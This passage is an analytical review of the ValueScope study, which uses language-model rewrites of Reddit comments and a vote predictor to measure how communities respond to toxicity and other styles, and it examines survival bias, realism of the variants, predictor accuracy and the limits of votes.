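Park and colleagues report the number of surviving variants for each community with all levels and all six aspects of style combined, so the survival rates for toxic variants are unknown. The overall rate of 67% is consistent with large differences between levels. For example, the average would be 67% if 80% of neutral and supportive variants survived, along with 55% of the somewhat toxic and 40% of the very toxic ones.

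Toxic variants probably survive less often than milder ones, because models refuse mainly at the toxic end of the scale and the similarity filter most often rejects comments with a lot of added abuse. Having fewer variants would not matter much, since tens of thousands would remain, but it would be a problem if the missing ones differed from the rest.

Suppose that half of a community's seed comments concern light subjects, such as lamps, and half concern sensitive ones, such as illness. A very toxic rewrite would lower the predicted score by 1 point on a light subject and by 5 on a sensitive one, so the true average is a fall of 3. Now suppose that 60% of the very toxic variants on light subjects survive but only 20% of those on sensitive subjects, because the model refuses more of them:

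average fall among survivors = (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 2

The community would seem a third less hostile to toxicity than it is. Subtracting each seed's score from its variant's score doesn't correct this, because the pairs from sensitive subjects are missing. Analysing only the seeds that kept all five variants would make the five levels comparable, but the results would apply mainly to light subjects. Researchers could at least publish the share of variants kept at each level and describe the seeds that lost their toxic variants.

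Survival also varies between communities. Dividing the published counts by 1.5 million gives the following rates for the highest and lowest:

| Community | Variants that survived |
|---|---|
| r/askscience | 82% |
| r/askwomen | 81% |
| r/wallstreetbets | 58% |
| r/wallstreetbetsnew | 52% |
| r/shittyaskscience | 51% |

The three lowest rates belong to a parody of r/askscience and two trading forums with a shared history. Image posts may account for part of the difference, because the preprocessing filter drops the comments beneath them. Jokes may account for another part, because they are hard to rewrite without changing their meaning. Whatever the cause, a comparison of r/askscience with its parody includes most of the variants from r/askscience but about half of those from the parody, and the missing half may contain much of what makes the parody distinctive.

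### What human readers thought of the survivors

Park and colleagues asked people who knew the communities to judge the variants that passed. For each topic, three annotators compared five seed comments per community with their variants, which produced 195 judgments across the 13 communities (3 × 5 × 13). The annotators rated 86% of the variants as at least "roughly equivalent" in meaning to their seeds, and 69% as "mostly" or "completely" equivalent. They also rated 96% of the variants as at least somewhat fluent, compared with 94% of the real comments.

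The variants did less well on whether they belonged in the community and whether a person had written them:

| Topic | Variants that could appear in the community | Variants judged human | Real comments judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 43% | 96% |
| Politics | 58% | 13% | 73% |
| Science | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| Finance | 70% | 78% | 42% |
| All | 71% | 50% | 81% |

Annotators judged 50% of the variants to be human-written, compared with 81% of real comments. If they had been guessing, the two figures would have been about the same, so they could tell the difference some of the time. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of comment was about 66%. Similarly, 71% of the variants were judged plausible for the community, compared with 91% of real comments.

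The political variants were by far the least convincing. In later interviews, annotators said that a comment being "politically correct" was a strong sign that a machine had written it. A model that softens political disagreement would be poorly suited to measuring how political communities react to hostility. However, 13% is only about six of 45 judgments, so the exact figure is unreliable.

The authorship figures are also inconsistent. Weighting the topics by their number of judgments gives 69% for real comments and 55% for variants, but the published totals are 81% and 50%. At least one figure is probably wrong. The finance row is the oddest, since it implies that annotators found machine-written comments much more human than real ones.

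There are no separate results for toxic variants, and the sample was too small to provide any. If the three annotators judged the same pairs, there were only 65 variants, spread over six aspects of style with five levels each. An even spread would include about two very toxic variants and two somewhat toxic ones. Even if every judgment were of a different pair, there would be only about 13 toxic variants. The check therefore supports the rewriting method in general but offers almost no support for its toxic variants.

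### People and classifiers disagree about realism

In larger studies, people often fail to spot machine-written comments, while software usually succeeds. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed people two discussions of the same Reddit post, one real and one machine-written, with the same length and structure. In the final data, 203 participants made 1,205 choices and picked the real discussion 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B wrote the other discussion and 66% when GPT-4o did.

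Readers seem to be no better at recognizing AI writing in longer texts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish news articles written by people from ones written by six language models. But news has a standard style that models can copy, so this is weak evidence about Reddit comments.

Software is much better at telling AI-written comments from real ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine downloadable models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained a classifier to separate those replies from real ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding samples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made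 the replies harder to detect, but the classifier still detected even the most convincing models about 75% to 85% of the time.

Text from chat models was easier to detect than text from versions without chat training, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no more convincing than smaller ones. ValueScope used a small chat model, but its task was easier. A model that writes a reply has to invent something to say, while a rewriting model can keep the seed's subject and many of its words. Pagan and colleagues' detection rates may therefore overstate how easily ValueScope's variants can be detected.

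The two sets of results are compatible because a classifier can learn patterns that a human reader has no chance to notice. Suppose a model uses a particular insult in 40% of its toxic comments, while people use it in 10% of theirs. A reader who didn't know this couldn't use it to tell them apart, but one who did would be right 65% of the time when judging single comments by that insult alone. With 50 comments from the same source, they would almost always be right, since they would expect to find the insult about 20 times if the model wrote the comments and about five times if people did.

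ValueScope's variants need to pass software tests of realism as well as human ones, because the approval predictor can respond to patterns that no reader would notice. Whether it does, and how this affects the estimate, is a separate question.

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on measurable features, such as word count, sentiment and a toxicity score, to find out which ones distinguished the models' text from human writing. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. Better prompts reduced many of the other differences, but toxicity became relatively more important on X and Reddit. The Reddit data came from r/politics, so this finding fits the poor results for ValueScope's political variants.

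They also found that the most human-sounding replies were usually not the closest in meaning to what the real user had written. On Reddit, the prompts that made replies hardest to detect lowered their median similarity to the real replies from 0.25 to 0.20. In another test, each model wrote 20 candidate replies, and the researchers chose the most human-sounding one and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. These were the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

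An overlap close to chance suggests that the two qualities are unrelated rather than opposed, so ValueScope's similarity filter can't be relied on to pick out natural-sounding variants. A researcher who wants both qualities has to test for both, and will probably have to discard many more variants.

### Too mild, too toxic, or just repetitive?

A feature can help identify machine text without showing whether the machine uses too much or too little of it. Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants in the Collective Turing Test how they had recognised the machine-written discussions, and the answers suggest that machine text is too mild. Of the answers from the most successful participants, 49% mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and 21% mentioned formality. Some participants noticed the lack of swearing. But the models had only been asked to behave like Reddit users, not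 to be rude.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues found that models imitating real people wrote too few or too many toxic replies, depending on what information they were given about each person. They had six models reply to posts about the 2024 US election in place of 1,186 real users of X. About 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. When the models were given only a user's political leaning, they wrote few toxic replies. When they were also given 30 of the user's past posts, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

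The researchers then compared each reply with the 30 posts the model had received. A faithful imitation would, on average, be more toxic than about half of them. Nearly all the models tended to score above that midpoint, and the larger versions often wrote replies more toxic than most of the user's own posts. Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration", meaning that a model overdoes a person's most noticeable traits. The same happened with emoji, which were absent from 87% of the human posts but appeared in about half of one model family's replies.

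Tests published in 2026 also point in different directions:

- Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared machine-written cyberbullying with conversations that teenagers had role-played. GPT-4o toned down the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama 3.3 came closest, although it blurred the differences between bullies, victims and their supporters.
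- In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote comments that were angrier and less joyful than those of the Reddit users it was imitating.
- Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found the opposite tendency in Qwen3 8B, whose replies on X expressed positive emotions more often than human replies did.

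These results differ because the models and instructions differ, so there is no general answer to whether language models are too toxic or too polite. However, Kazemi and colleagues found that all three of their models reproduced the broad pattern of bullies holding power over victims, but not its strength. If this carries over to rewriting, "very toxic" variants will usually be more toxic than "somewhat toxic" ones, but neither group will necessarily match the real comments that people would describe in those words.

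ValueScope's requests combine features of several of these studies. They include a definition of each level but no examples of how the community's members insult one another, which could make the variants generic. They also include a direct order to be toxic, which could make the variants crude. Pletenev and colleagues gave their models a similar order, asking for toxic language and, if possible, profanity. The ten machine-written sets contained between 293 and 386 distinct insults each, compared with 390 in the text written by people.

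At the top of that range the gap is trivial, and how often each insult appears may matter more. The most common swear word in Qwen3 32B's text appeared 15,413 times and made up 56% of all uses of its five most common terms. The equivalent share was 42% in human text and 41% for Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as ValueScope's model. However, Llama 3 8B used fewer distinct insults than people did, which suggests that it lacked some of the rarer ones, possibly including in-jokes that members of a community regard as friendly.

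This kind of repetition is hard to notice in small samples. Nudo and colleagues found that the models' vocabulary looked richer than human users' over a few posts but poorer over many. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) tested one setup whose comments scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on a measure of self-repetition, while human comments scored between 0.06 and 0.08. Using several models and directing each comment to a different aspect of the topic brought the results much closer to human variety. ValueScope used a single model, but its 50,000 seeds per community supply variety that comments written from scratch would lack. Repetition is more likely in what the model adds, which in a toxic variant is the toxicity.

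Further training on real comments may make generated comments more realistic. Münker and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 real replies, after which its replies were closer to human ones and harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues found that such training helped chat models most but made some models without chat training easier to detect. The method also needs toxic comments as examples, and strictly moderated communities have few of them.

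The models in these tests date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might write more convincing insults or refuse more often. Detection also depends on the tool, so one detector may flag a variant that another misses. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), one detector reliably recognised Reddit comments by both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while another reliably recognised only those by GPT-4o.

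It would be fairly simple to test directly whether ValueScope's toxic variants read like real comments. Researchers could mix real comments that people had rated "very toxic" with variants rated at the same level, then ask community members to tell them apart and train a new classifier to do the same. Matching the two groups on toxicity would prevent the variants from being identified just because they were milder. Strictly moderated communities might not have enough very toxic real comments, but r/wallstreetbets, with 49 million comments in the raw data, probably would.

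## How is community approval predicted, and how accurate is the prediction?

ValueScope's main return potential curves are based on predicted votes, so the approval predictor limits their accuracy. Park and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of their 13 communities.

### How the predictor learns from votes

Park and colleagues started from DialogRPT, a model that ranks replies by how popular they are likely to be. Gao, Zhang and colleagues made DialogRPT by training another model, DialoGPT, on Reddit votes from 2011 and 2012 (*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, 2020). DialoGPT, which is also the model behind ValueScope's fluency filter, is a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

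Raw scores make poor training data, because a comment can score highly just by arriving early or appearing under a popular post. Gao and colleagues therefore used 40.7 million pairs of replies that met three conditions:

- Both replies answered the same post or comment.
- They appeared within an hour of each other.
- Their net scores differed by at least a minimum amount.

DialogRPT gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and training penalises it for scoring the less popular of two replies higher. In one example, someone writes "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). DialogRPT scores the reply "Me too!" at 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook at 0.61.

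Park and colleagues then trained a copy of DialogRPT on each community's own comments from 2019 to 2023, and changed the task. Instead of ranking two replies, each copy predicts the logarithm of a comment's net score. Training minimises the squared error:

error = (predicted log score − actual log score)²

The data include only comments that replied directly to a post and appeared within a day of it. Quarrels often develop further down a thread, so the predictor may learn little about how voters treat insults traded in an argument.

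The logarithm is there because a small fraction of Reddit comments get most of the votes. Without it, a few comments with thousands of points would dominate the training. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 points to 5 counts the same as a rise from 200 to 500.

Because the predictor learns to estimate the average logarithm of the score, its predictions describe how a comment usually does and give little weight to rare high scores. Suppose a certain kind of insult gets 1 point nine times out of ten, but once in ten times it becomes a favourite joke and gets 1,000. Its average score is about 101, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a score of only 2.

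A bigger problem is that zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and Park and colleagues do not explain what they did with comments that had such scores. A new Reddit comment starts with one point, so a score of zero or less means that more readers voted it down than up. These comments are the clearest evidence of disapproval in the data. There are several ways to handle them:

- Leave them out. The predictor then learns nothing from comments that readers rejected.
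- Raise them all to 1 point. A comment with −50 points then looks the same as one that everybody ignored.
- Use a signed logarithm, which replaces a score s with log(1 + |s|) and puts a minus sign in front if s is negative. This keeps both the order of the scores and some of the distance between them.

Under either of the first two, the predictor could distinguish popular comments from unpopular ones, but not whether an unpopular comment was hated or just overlooked. The curves could still fall below zero because they plot changes relative to the seed, but they would understate how strongly a community punishes toxicity.

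### How much of the accuracy comes from the text?

Park and colleagues tested the predictor on random pairs of real comments from the same community, checking how often it gave the higher prediction to the comment with the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tried four versions of the predictor, each with more information than the last.

| Information given to the predictor | Average accuracy | Lowest community | Highest community |
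|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 61.7% | 58.9% (r/libertarian) | 70.8% (r/wallstreetbetsnew) |
| Comment and title | 66.1% | 61.4% (r/libertarian) | 75.8% (r/wallstreetbetsnew) |
| Comment, title and time | 73.9% | 67.3% (r/libertarian) | 80.8% (r/askwomen) |
| Comment, title, time and author | 73.5% | 69.1% (r/wallstreetbets) | 80.0% (r/askwomen) |

They chose the third version. It is 23.9 percentage points more accurate than guessing, and the text alone accounts for 11.7 of those points. An outlier, r/wallstreetbetsnew, raises the text-only figure. The other 12 communities average 60.8% accuracy on text alone.

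The title and the time probably help mainly by indicating how many people saw a comment, which has little to do with what members approve of. Some titles suggest that a post drew many readers. The time may indicate whether a comment arrived early, and Gao and colleagues found that earlier replies get more votes. Because the data span five years, the time may also indicate how large the community was when the comment was posted.

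A seed and its variant share the same title and time, so knowing that a post drew many readers doesn't help predict which version readers would prefer. The 73.9% figure therefore overstates how well the predictor can compare the two versions, which is what ValueScope needs it to do. The text-only figure of about 62% is a better guide, but it may be slightly too low, since the title also helps the predictor judge whether a comment such as "Coffee and music" fits the post.

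A fairer test would use real comments that appeared under the same post at about the same time. DialogRPT was right 68.3% of the time in its own test, which comes close to this. But Gao and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, which are the hardest to judge. A rule based only on length was right 53.1% of the time, and one based on the average popularity of each word was right 57.1% of the time.

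Even this wouldn't show how well the predictor predicts the effect of tone on approval. Two random comments differ in subject, usefulness and wit, which should be the same in a seed and its variant. A predictor could reach 62% by scoring useful answers higher, even if it had learned almost nothing about how readers respond to rudeness.

Any one aspect of style may also have only a small effect on votes. In *PrefPalette*, Li and colleagues identified verbosity as one of the two most important attributes in r/AskHistorians, a community known for long and careful answers. Yet the correlation between a comment's length and its score there was only 0.12, so length accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. Toxicity may matter more than length, but the predictor could miss an effect as small as length's and still look accurate.

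A predictor with modest accuracy on single pairs can still be useful for estimating a community's average reaction. Much of the variation in votes is luck, which no model could predict, and random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of variants. But if the predictor consistently underestimates how much members dislike insults, the average will be wrong by the same amount, however many variants there are. Park and colleagues could check for this by reporting accuracy separately for toxic comments, but they report only one figure per community.

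The accuracy tests also check only whether the predictor ranks comments correctly, while a return potential curve depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose a seed has 5 points and a toxic comment would get −20. A predictor that gives the toxic comment 4 points has ranked the two correctly, but it predicts near indifference where the community would strongly disapprove. The potential return difference, which adds up approval and disapproval across the whole scale, is especially sensitive to such errors.

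Accuracy also varies between communities, and it isn't clear why. Park and colleagues suggest that political communities are harder to predict because their discussions are ideologically charged and change quickly. This fits r/libertarian, the least predictable of the 13 communities, but not r/democrats, which is above average at 75.7%. Two finance communities, r/stocks and r/wallstreetbets, are also slightly less predictable than r/republican, at 70.3% each compared with 70.9%. Because accuracy varies, comparisons between communities may reflect differences in the predictors as well as in the members.

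### Accuracy falls on later comments

Li and colleagues later rebuilt ValueScope's predictor on a newer language model with a billion parameters and compared it with their own predictor. They trained both on comments from 2022 and tested them on other comments from that year and on comments from January 2023.

| Predictor | 2022 comments | January 2023 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text and post, without the time | 80.9% | 56.2% |
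| ValueScope's design, which adds the time | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette, which adds 19 attributes of style and values | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The 2022 figures are averages over 45 communities, and accuracy varied widely among them. ValueScope's design was right 90.5% of the time in r/AskHistorians but only 68.7% of the time in r/NoStupidQuestions.

The fall in accuracy is surprisingly large, since a community's tastes are unlikely to change that much between 2022 and January 2023. More likely, the predictors relied partly on things specific to 2022, such as news stories and running jokes, or the two sets of comments differed in some other way. In either case, much of the high accuracy on the 2022 comments didn't come from learning lasting norms.

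The version without the time is the most worrying for ValueScope, because it had to rely on the text and the post. It was right on only 56.2% of the later comments, not much better than guessing. ValueScope's seeds come from the same five years as its training data, so this problem may not affect them. But anyone who wanted to use an old predictor to monitor a community today would have to retrain it.

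### Can other models do better?

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of methods on 75,000 comments from 15 communities, two of which, r/askscience and r/askwomen, are also in ValueScope. Half the comments had scores in the top 5% for their community, and half in the bottom 70%. The task was to tell the two groups apart.

Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method gives a random comment from the top group a higher score than a random comment from the bottom group, with ties counting as half. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

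For example, suppose a method gives two top comments scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary comments scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a top comment with an ordinary one. The top comment with 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary comments, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than two, so AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on one community | 0.74 |
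| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with further training and the parent comment | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, with a description of the community and the parent comment | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, without further training | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the comment and a description of the community | 0.53 |
| Ranking the least toxic comments highest | 0.45 |

ModernBERT, a small model suited to classifying text, did better than chat models many times its size. Asking the chat models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. Goyal and colleagues conclude that models have to learn a community's preferences from examples and can't work them out from a description. *PrefPalette* reports a similar result, with GPT-4o choosing the more popular of two comments only 57.9% of the time. More capable models have come out since both studies, and they may do better.

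With simple prompts, the chat models failed to recognise over 80% of the top comments. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected popular comments for being short, witty or casually profane. Such errors would be particularly harmful in a study of toxicity, because researchers who used the model to predict approval could mistake its tendency to reject profanity for the community's disapproval.

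DialogRPT's poor result supports ValueScope's decision to train it further on each community. It is less clear that each community needs its own predictor, because ModernBERT did almost as well when it was trained on all 15 communities together. Perhaps most of what makes a comment popular is the same across communities. But each single-community model did slightly better with only a fifteenth of the data, which suggests that local preferences matter too.

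The last row of the table shows that ranking comments by low toxicity predicted popularity slightly worse than guessing, so the top comments tended to be a little more toxic than the ordinary ones. This doesn't show that toxicity made them popular, since the two groups also differed in many other ways and Goyal and colleagues left out all deleted comments.

### Why these figures aren't comparable

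It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that predictors have improved since 2020. However, each test asked a different question.

| Test | Comments compared | Best or main result |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | Replies to the same post or comment, within an hour, with a minimum difference in score | 68.3% |
| ValueScope | Any two comments from one community | 73.9% |
| ValueScope's design in *PrefPalette* | Two comments on the same post, both from 2022 | 83.7% |
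| *VASTU* | One comment from the top 5% and one from the bottom 70% | 0.74 AUROC |

The AUROC of 0.74 and the accuracy of 73.9% are not directly comparable, even though AUROC is also a kind of accuracy on pairs. ValueScope's random pairs include many comments with close scores, such as 6 and 7 points, while *VASTU* has no such pairs.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the predicted and actual log scores have a joint normal distribution (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of ρ. The accuracy on random pairs is then:

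accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

ValueScope's text-only accuracy of 61.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. A predictor with that correlation would get an AUROC of about 0.75 on *VASTU*'s task, because comments in the top 5% are so far from those in the bottom 70%. This is only an approximation, since Reddit scores don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that ValueScope's text-only version may be about as good as the best model in *VASTU*, which got 0.74.

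### What votes leave out

Even a perfect predictor would predict only votes, which are an incomplete record of what a community thinks. The most serious gap for a study of toxicity is that Park and colleagues excluded deleted comments from the training data.

One reason to distrust the predictor's scores for toxic variants is that it is trained only on comments that were not deleted. Suppose 100 people post toxic comments. Sixty of the comments average −10 points before someone deletes them, and the other 40 average +2. The true average is −5.2, but a predictor trained only on the remaining 40 would predict about +2. Including the deleted comments would be hard because moderators often act before many people have voted.

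Votes also depend on how many people see a comment:

net score = number of viewers × (share who vote up − share who vote down)

A comment's score depends on how many people see it. If 5% of viewers vote a comment up and 1% vote it down, it gets 40 points from 1,000 viewers but only 4 from 100. Taking the logarithm of the score partly solves this problem. If 3% of viewers would vote a toxic version up and 1% would vote it down, its score would be half the original's, and the difference between the two log scores would be the same for both audience sizes. This works only if both versions have the same number of viewers.

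In practice, the polite and toxic versions of a comment often wouldn't reach the same number of people, because Reddit can show highly rated comments first. If the polite version rose to the top and reached 3,000 people while the toxic one reached 1,000, their scores might be 120 and 20. The polite version's score would be six times as high, but its score per viewer would be only twice as high. Early votes could also exaggerate the difference by influencing later voters, who can see that others like a comment.

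Gao and colleagues give social influence and unequal visibility as possible reasons why votes are a distorted measure of quality. They cite experiments by Salganik, Dodds and Watts with an artificial cultural market, and Stoddard's finding that posts of similar quality can receive very different numbers of upvotes. Early chance events may therefore determine much of a comment's score. Averaging over many comments reduces this noise, but the scores still exaggerate real differences in quality.

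A vote doesn't show why someone cast it. A reader who upvotes a rude comment may enjoy the insult, or may agree with the point and put up with the tone. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2026) used a language model to identify what each of 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 communities expressed or offered. It found 64 values in the comments from 2016 and 72 in those from 2022. Existing tools for measuring prosocial behaviour, such as politeness and support, missed an average of 82% of these values.

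People can also react by replying, reporting the comment to a moderator or leaving, none of which changes the net score. In Gao and colleagues' data, the correlation between a comment's net score and its number of direct replies was only 0.35, so many comments start long discussions without winning many votes. An insult that starts a 50-comment argument might have the same score as a remark that everyone ignored, although it affects the community quite differently.

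Leaving the community matters most, because people who leave stop voting. Suppose an insult gets 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, for a net score of 20. If 30 of the people who dislike insults then leave, the next insult gets 60 upvotes and 10 downvotes, for a net score of 50. The community would seem more tolerant, although nobody had changed their mind. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity refers to language that makes people leave a discussion, an effect that votes measure particularly poorly.

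Surveys can reach members who rarely vote and reveal differences that an average hides. In the survey by Weld and colleagues, 171 communities ranked safety as the most important of nine values and 176 ranked it as the least important. Moderators considered it more important than other members did. Weld and colleagues also warn that vulnerable members may be too few to affect a community's average. Net scores can hide their views in the same way. However, the survey didn't reach people who had decided not to join.

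Weld and colleagues also tested whether public data could replace a survey. They used 14 features, such as a community's age and size, to predict whether its members' answers about each value fell in the top or bottom quarter. The AUROC was 0.667, and using 74 features didn't improve it much. A language model that reads the comments might do better, because comments contain far more information than these features. Park and colleagues compared their results with community rules and earlier research, but they didn't ask members whether the predicted reactions matched their own.

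## What have the variants shown, and do votes on real comments agree?

In all 13 communities, Park and colleagues found that supportive variants had higher predicted scores than toxic ones. The communities differed in how strong this preference was:

- In the science communities, toxic variants lost predicted votes and supportive ones gained them. The preference was stronger in r/askscience and in r/asksciencediscussion, a more open forum on similar subjects, than in the parody r/shittyaskscience.
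- r/askmen disapproved of toxic and rude comments more than r/askwomen and r/asktransgender did.
- All four finance communities disapproved of rude comments, and r/wallstreetbets disapproved most.
- r/democrats and r/republican had similar, moderate preferences for politeness, while r/libertarian strongly preferred supportive comments.

Humour, sarcasm and length mattered more to these communities than toxicity in every topic, judging by the potential return difference (total reward minus total punishment). The difference was positive in all the communities, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign of a generally supportive atmosphere. But if they calculated it from their main curves, which compare each variant with its seed, a positive difference shows only that rewriting raised predicted scores more than it lowered them.

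### How firm are the differences between communities?

The curves show approval in standard deviations, a unit that depends on how widely scores vary. Suppose an insult halves a comment's score in two communities, but scores vary twice as much in one of them. If Park and colleagues standardised each community separately, the insult would appear to lower approval half as much in the community with more varied scores, although members of both communities reacted in the same way.

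Preferences in r/shittyaskscience were very weak on all six aspects of style, which Park and colleagues attribute to the tolerance of a parody forum. But a predictor that had learned little from the text would also produce flat curves. From the text alone, the predictor for r/shittyaskscience was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for r/askscience. Evidence that the forum is particularly tolerant of toxicity would require its toxicity curve to be flatter than its other curves.

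Real comments offer some independent evidence. Park and colleagues measured how people's style changed between two related communities where they posted.

| Same people, moving from one community to another | Change in politeness | Change in supportiveness |
|---|---|---|
| r/askscience to r/shittyaskscience | −0.275 | −0.308 |
| r/wallstreetbets to r/stocks | +0.084 | +0.092 |
| r/wallstreetbets to r/pennystocks | +0.091 | +0.094 |
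| r/askwomen to r/askmen | −0.015 | −0.022 |

People write far less supportively in the parody than in r/askscience, which fits the predicted difference in approval. They write almost the same way in r/askmen and r/askwomen, so the stronger disapproval of toxicity predicted for r/askmen doesn't show in how people write there. That doesn't refute the prediction, because people can disapprove of toxicity without being any less toxic themselves.

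### Does r/wallstreetbets really dislike rudeness?

The r/wallstreetbets result is the most surprising, given the subreddit's reputation for profanity. People who post in both subreddits write more rudely there than in r/stocks. In 2021, some r/wallstreetbets members were unhappy enough with its culture to found r/wallstreetbetsnew as a less toxic alternative.

It may still be true, since readers who see a lot of insults could grow tired of them and vote them down. But r/wallstreetbets also showed the strongest disapproval of very casual comments and a marked dislike of serious ones. It would be odd for a forum full of slang and jokes to object to casual language more than r/stocks does.

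The variants may have contained the wrong sort of rudeness. The rewriting request didn't name the community, so the model had little to indicate that it was writing for r/wallstreetbets. *Suum Cuique* (Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) gives an example of what it might miss. Most of Reddit treats "autistic" as derogatory when people use it as a label, but members of r/wallstreetbets use it to describe themselves. A model without this information will write insults that sound like an outsider's. The predicted disapproval could then be accurate for those insults but of little use for predicting reactions to the ones members actually exchange.

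### Agreement with written rules

Park and colleagues checked their results mainly against community rules and earlier research. For example, r/askscience's guidelines discourage offensive language and encourage helpful answers, which fits the community's preference for supportive comments. The general preference for supportiveness also fits Reddiquette, Reddit's informal sitewide code of conduct.

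This is reassuring, but the toxicity results were unlikely to fail such a check. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning* (Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, 2020) cites earlier research that found norms against personal attacks in almost every subreddit. A predictor that gave toxic comments low scores everywhere, regardless of what members thought, would agree with the rules just as well. Differences between communities are more informative, but rules seldom show how much a community dislikes something.

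Park and colleagues also looked for matching rules after seeing the curves. Their results on humour in r/askscience show why this matters. They report in the main text that the community prefers serious comments, and point to its rule that "memes or jokes are not allowed". But they report in an appendix that the community likes humorous comments significantly more than the other two science communities do. They admit that this seems counter-intuitive, and suggest that a funny comment that still follows the rules is usually a good one.

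Taken literally, both statements can be true only if the curve is high at both ends. Suppose that in r/askscience, making a comment more serious raises its predicted approval by 0.5 and making it funnier raises it by 0.4, while making it funnier raises it by only 0.1 in the other two communities. The curve for r/askscience then peaks at the serious end, even though r/askscience likes humour more than the other two do. But Park and colleagues describe no such shape, and neither of their explanations gives a reason to expect it.

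The bigger problem is that they reconciled the rules both with a liking for seriousness and with a liking for humour. If either result would have counted as agreement, agreement is weak evidence that the result is right. It would be more convincing to write down the expected curve for each community before running the models, or to ask people who had read only the rules to match each curve to its community.

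### Changes over time

Park and colleagues also used ValueScope to follow norms from 2019 to 2023. In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of supportive comments rose steeply around the 2020 US election and then declined. Park and colleagues suggest that the election shaped the communities' norms, but here they measured approval as the average predicted score, with no seed comment for comparison. An election also brings more readers, who cast more votes on comments of every kind. Approval of humour rose and fell at the same time, as one would expect if traffic caused both changes.

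They then tested whether a norm's strength before 2021 predicted how much it would change afterwards. Norms changed more when approval was stronger and when members agreed less, which matches Jackson's idea that norms are unstable when people care a lot but disagree. For supportiveness, strength alone explained 4% of the variation in the changes, the lowest of the six aspects, and strength and agreement together explained 10%.

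Part of this link may arise because they calculated the change as earlier approval minus later approval, so earlier approval is part of both quantities being compared. Suppose a community's true approval of some behaviour is 1.0 in both periods, but random error raises the earlier estimate to 1.5. The later estimate will probably be closer to 1.0, so the norm will seem strong at first and then weaker, although nothing changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

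### What votes on real posts show

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) offers the best comparison with real votes. It examines which features of a post's text affected its chance of a high score, using 11 million Reddit posts from May to September 2020 in the 100 communities that gave the most "gold", a paid award.

The study is a quasi-experiment, which means that the researchers tried to imitate an experiment using data they didn't control:

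1. They counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its community that month.
2. For each of these posts, they drew about three others from the same community and day whose scores were in the bottom half.
3. They recorded each author's account age and, from an earlier two-week period, how often the author posted, how often moderators removed the posts, and how well the posts usually scored.
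4. Within each community, they grouped posts that had a similar chance of success on those facts alone.
5. They estimated the effect of each feature of the text within these groups, while also adjusting for the day and the hour.

The researchers measured toxicity with Detoxify, an automatic detector that rates each text from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in toxicity lowered a post's odds of a high score by about 5%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a post with a 25% chance of a high score would drop to about 24.1%. Several other features had much larger effects.

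| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the odds of a high score |
|---|---|
| Inviting broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | +43% |
| Ease of reading | +40% |
| Adverbs | +5% |
| Toxicity | −5% |
| Conjunctions, such as "and" | −8% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | −29% |

Toxicity did not significantly affect whether a post received gold or another paid award. But those awards are rare, so the study could easily have missed an effect of this size.

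The method assumes that, within each group, no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the votes. For example, if angry posts tend to be about events that people care about, those events could attract upvotes and hide part of the penalty for toxicity. Goyal and colleagues estimate that an unmeasured factor would have to be stronger than any they measured to remove their main effects, but warn that weaker findings are more fragile. An effect of 5% is one of the smaller ones.

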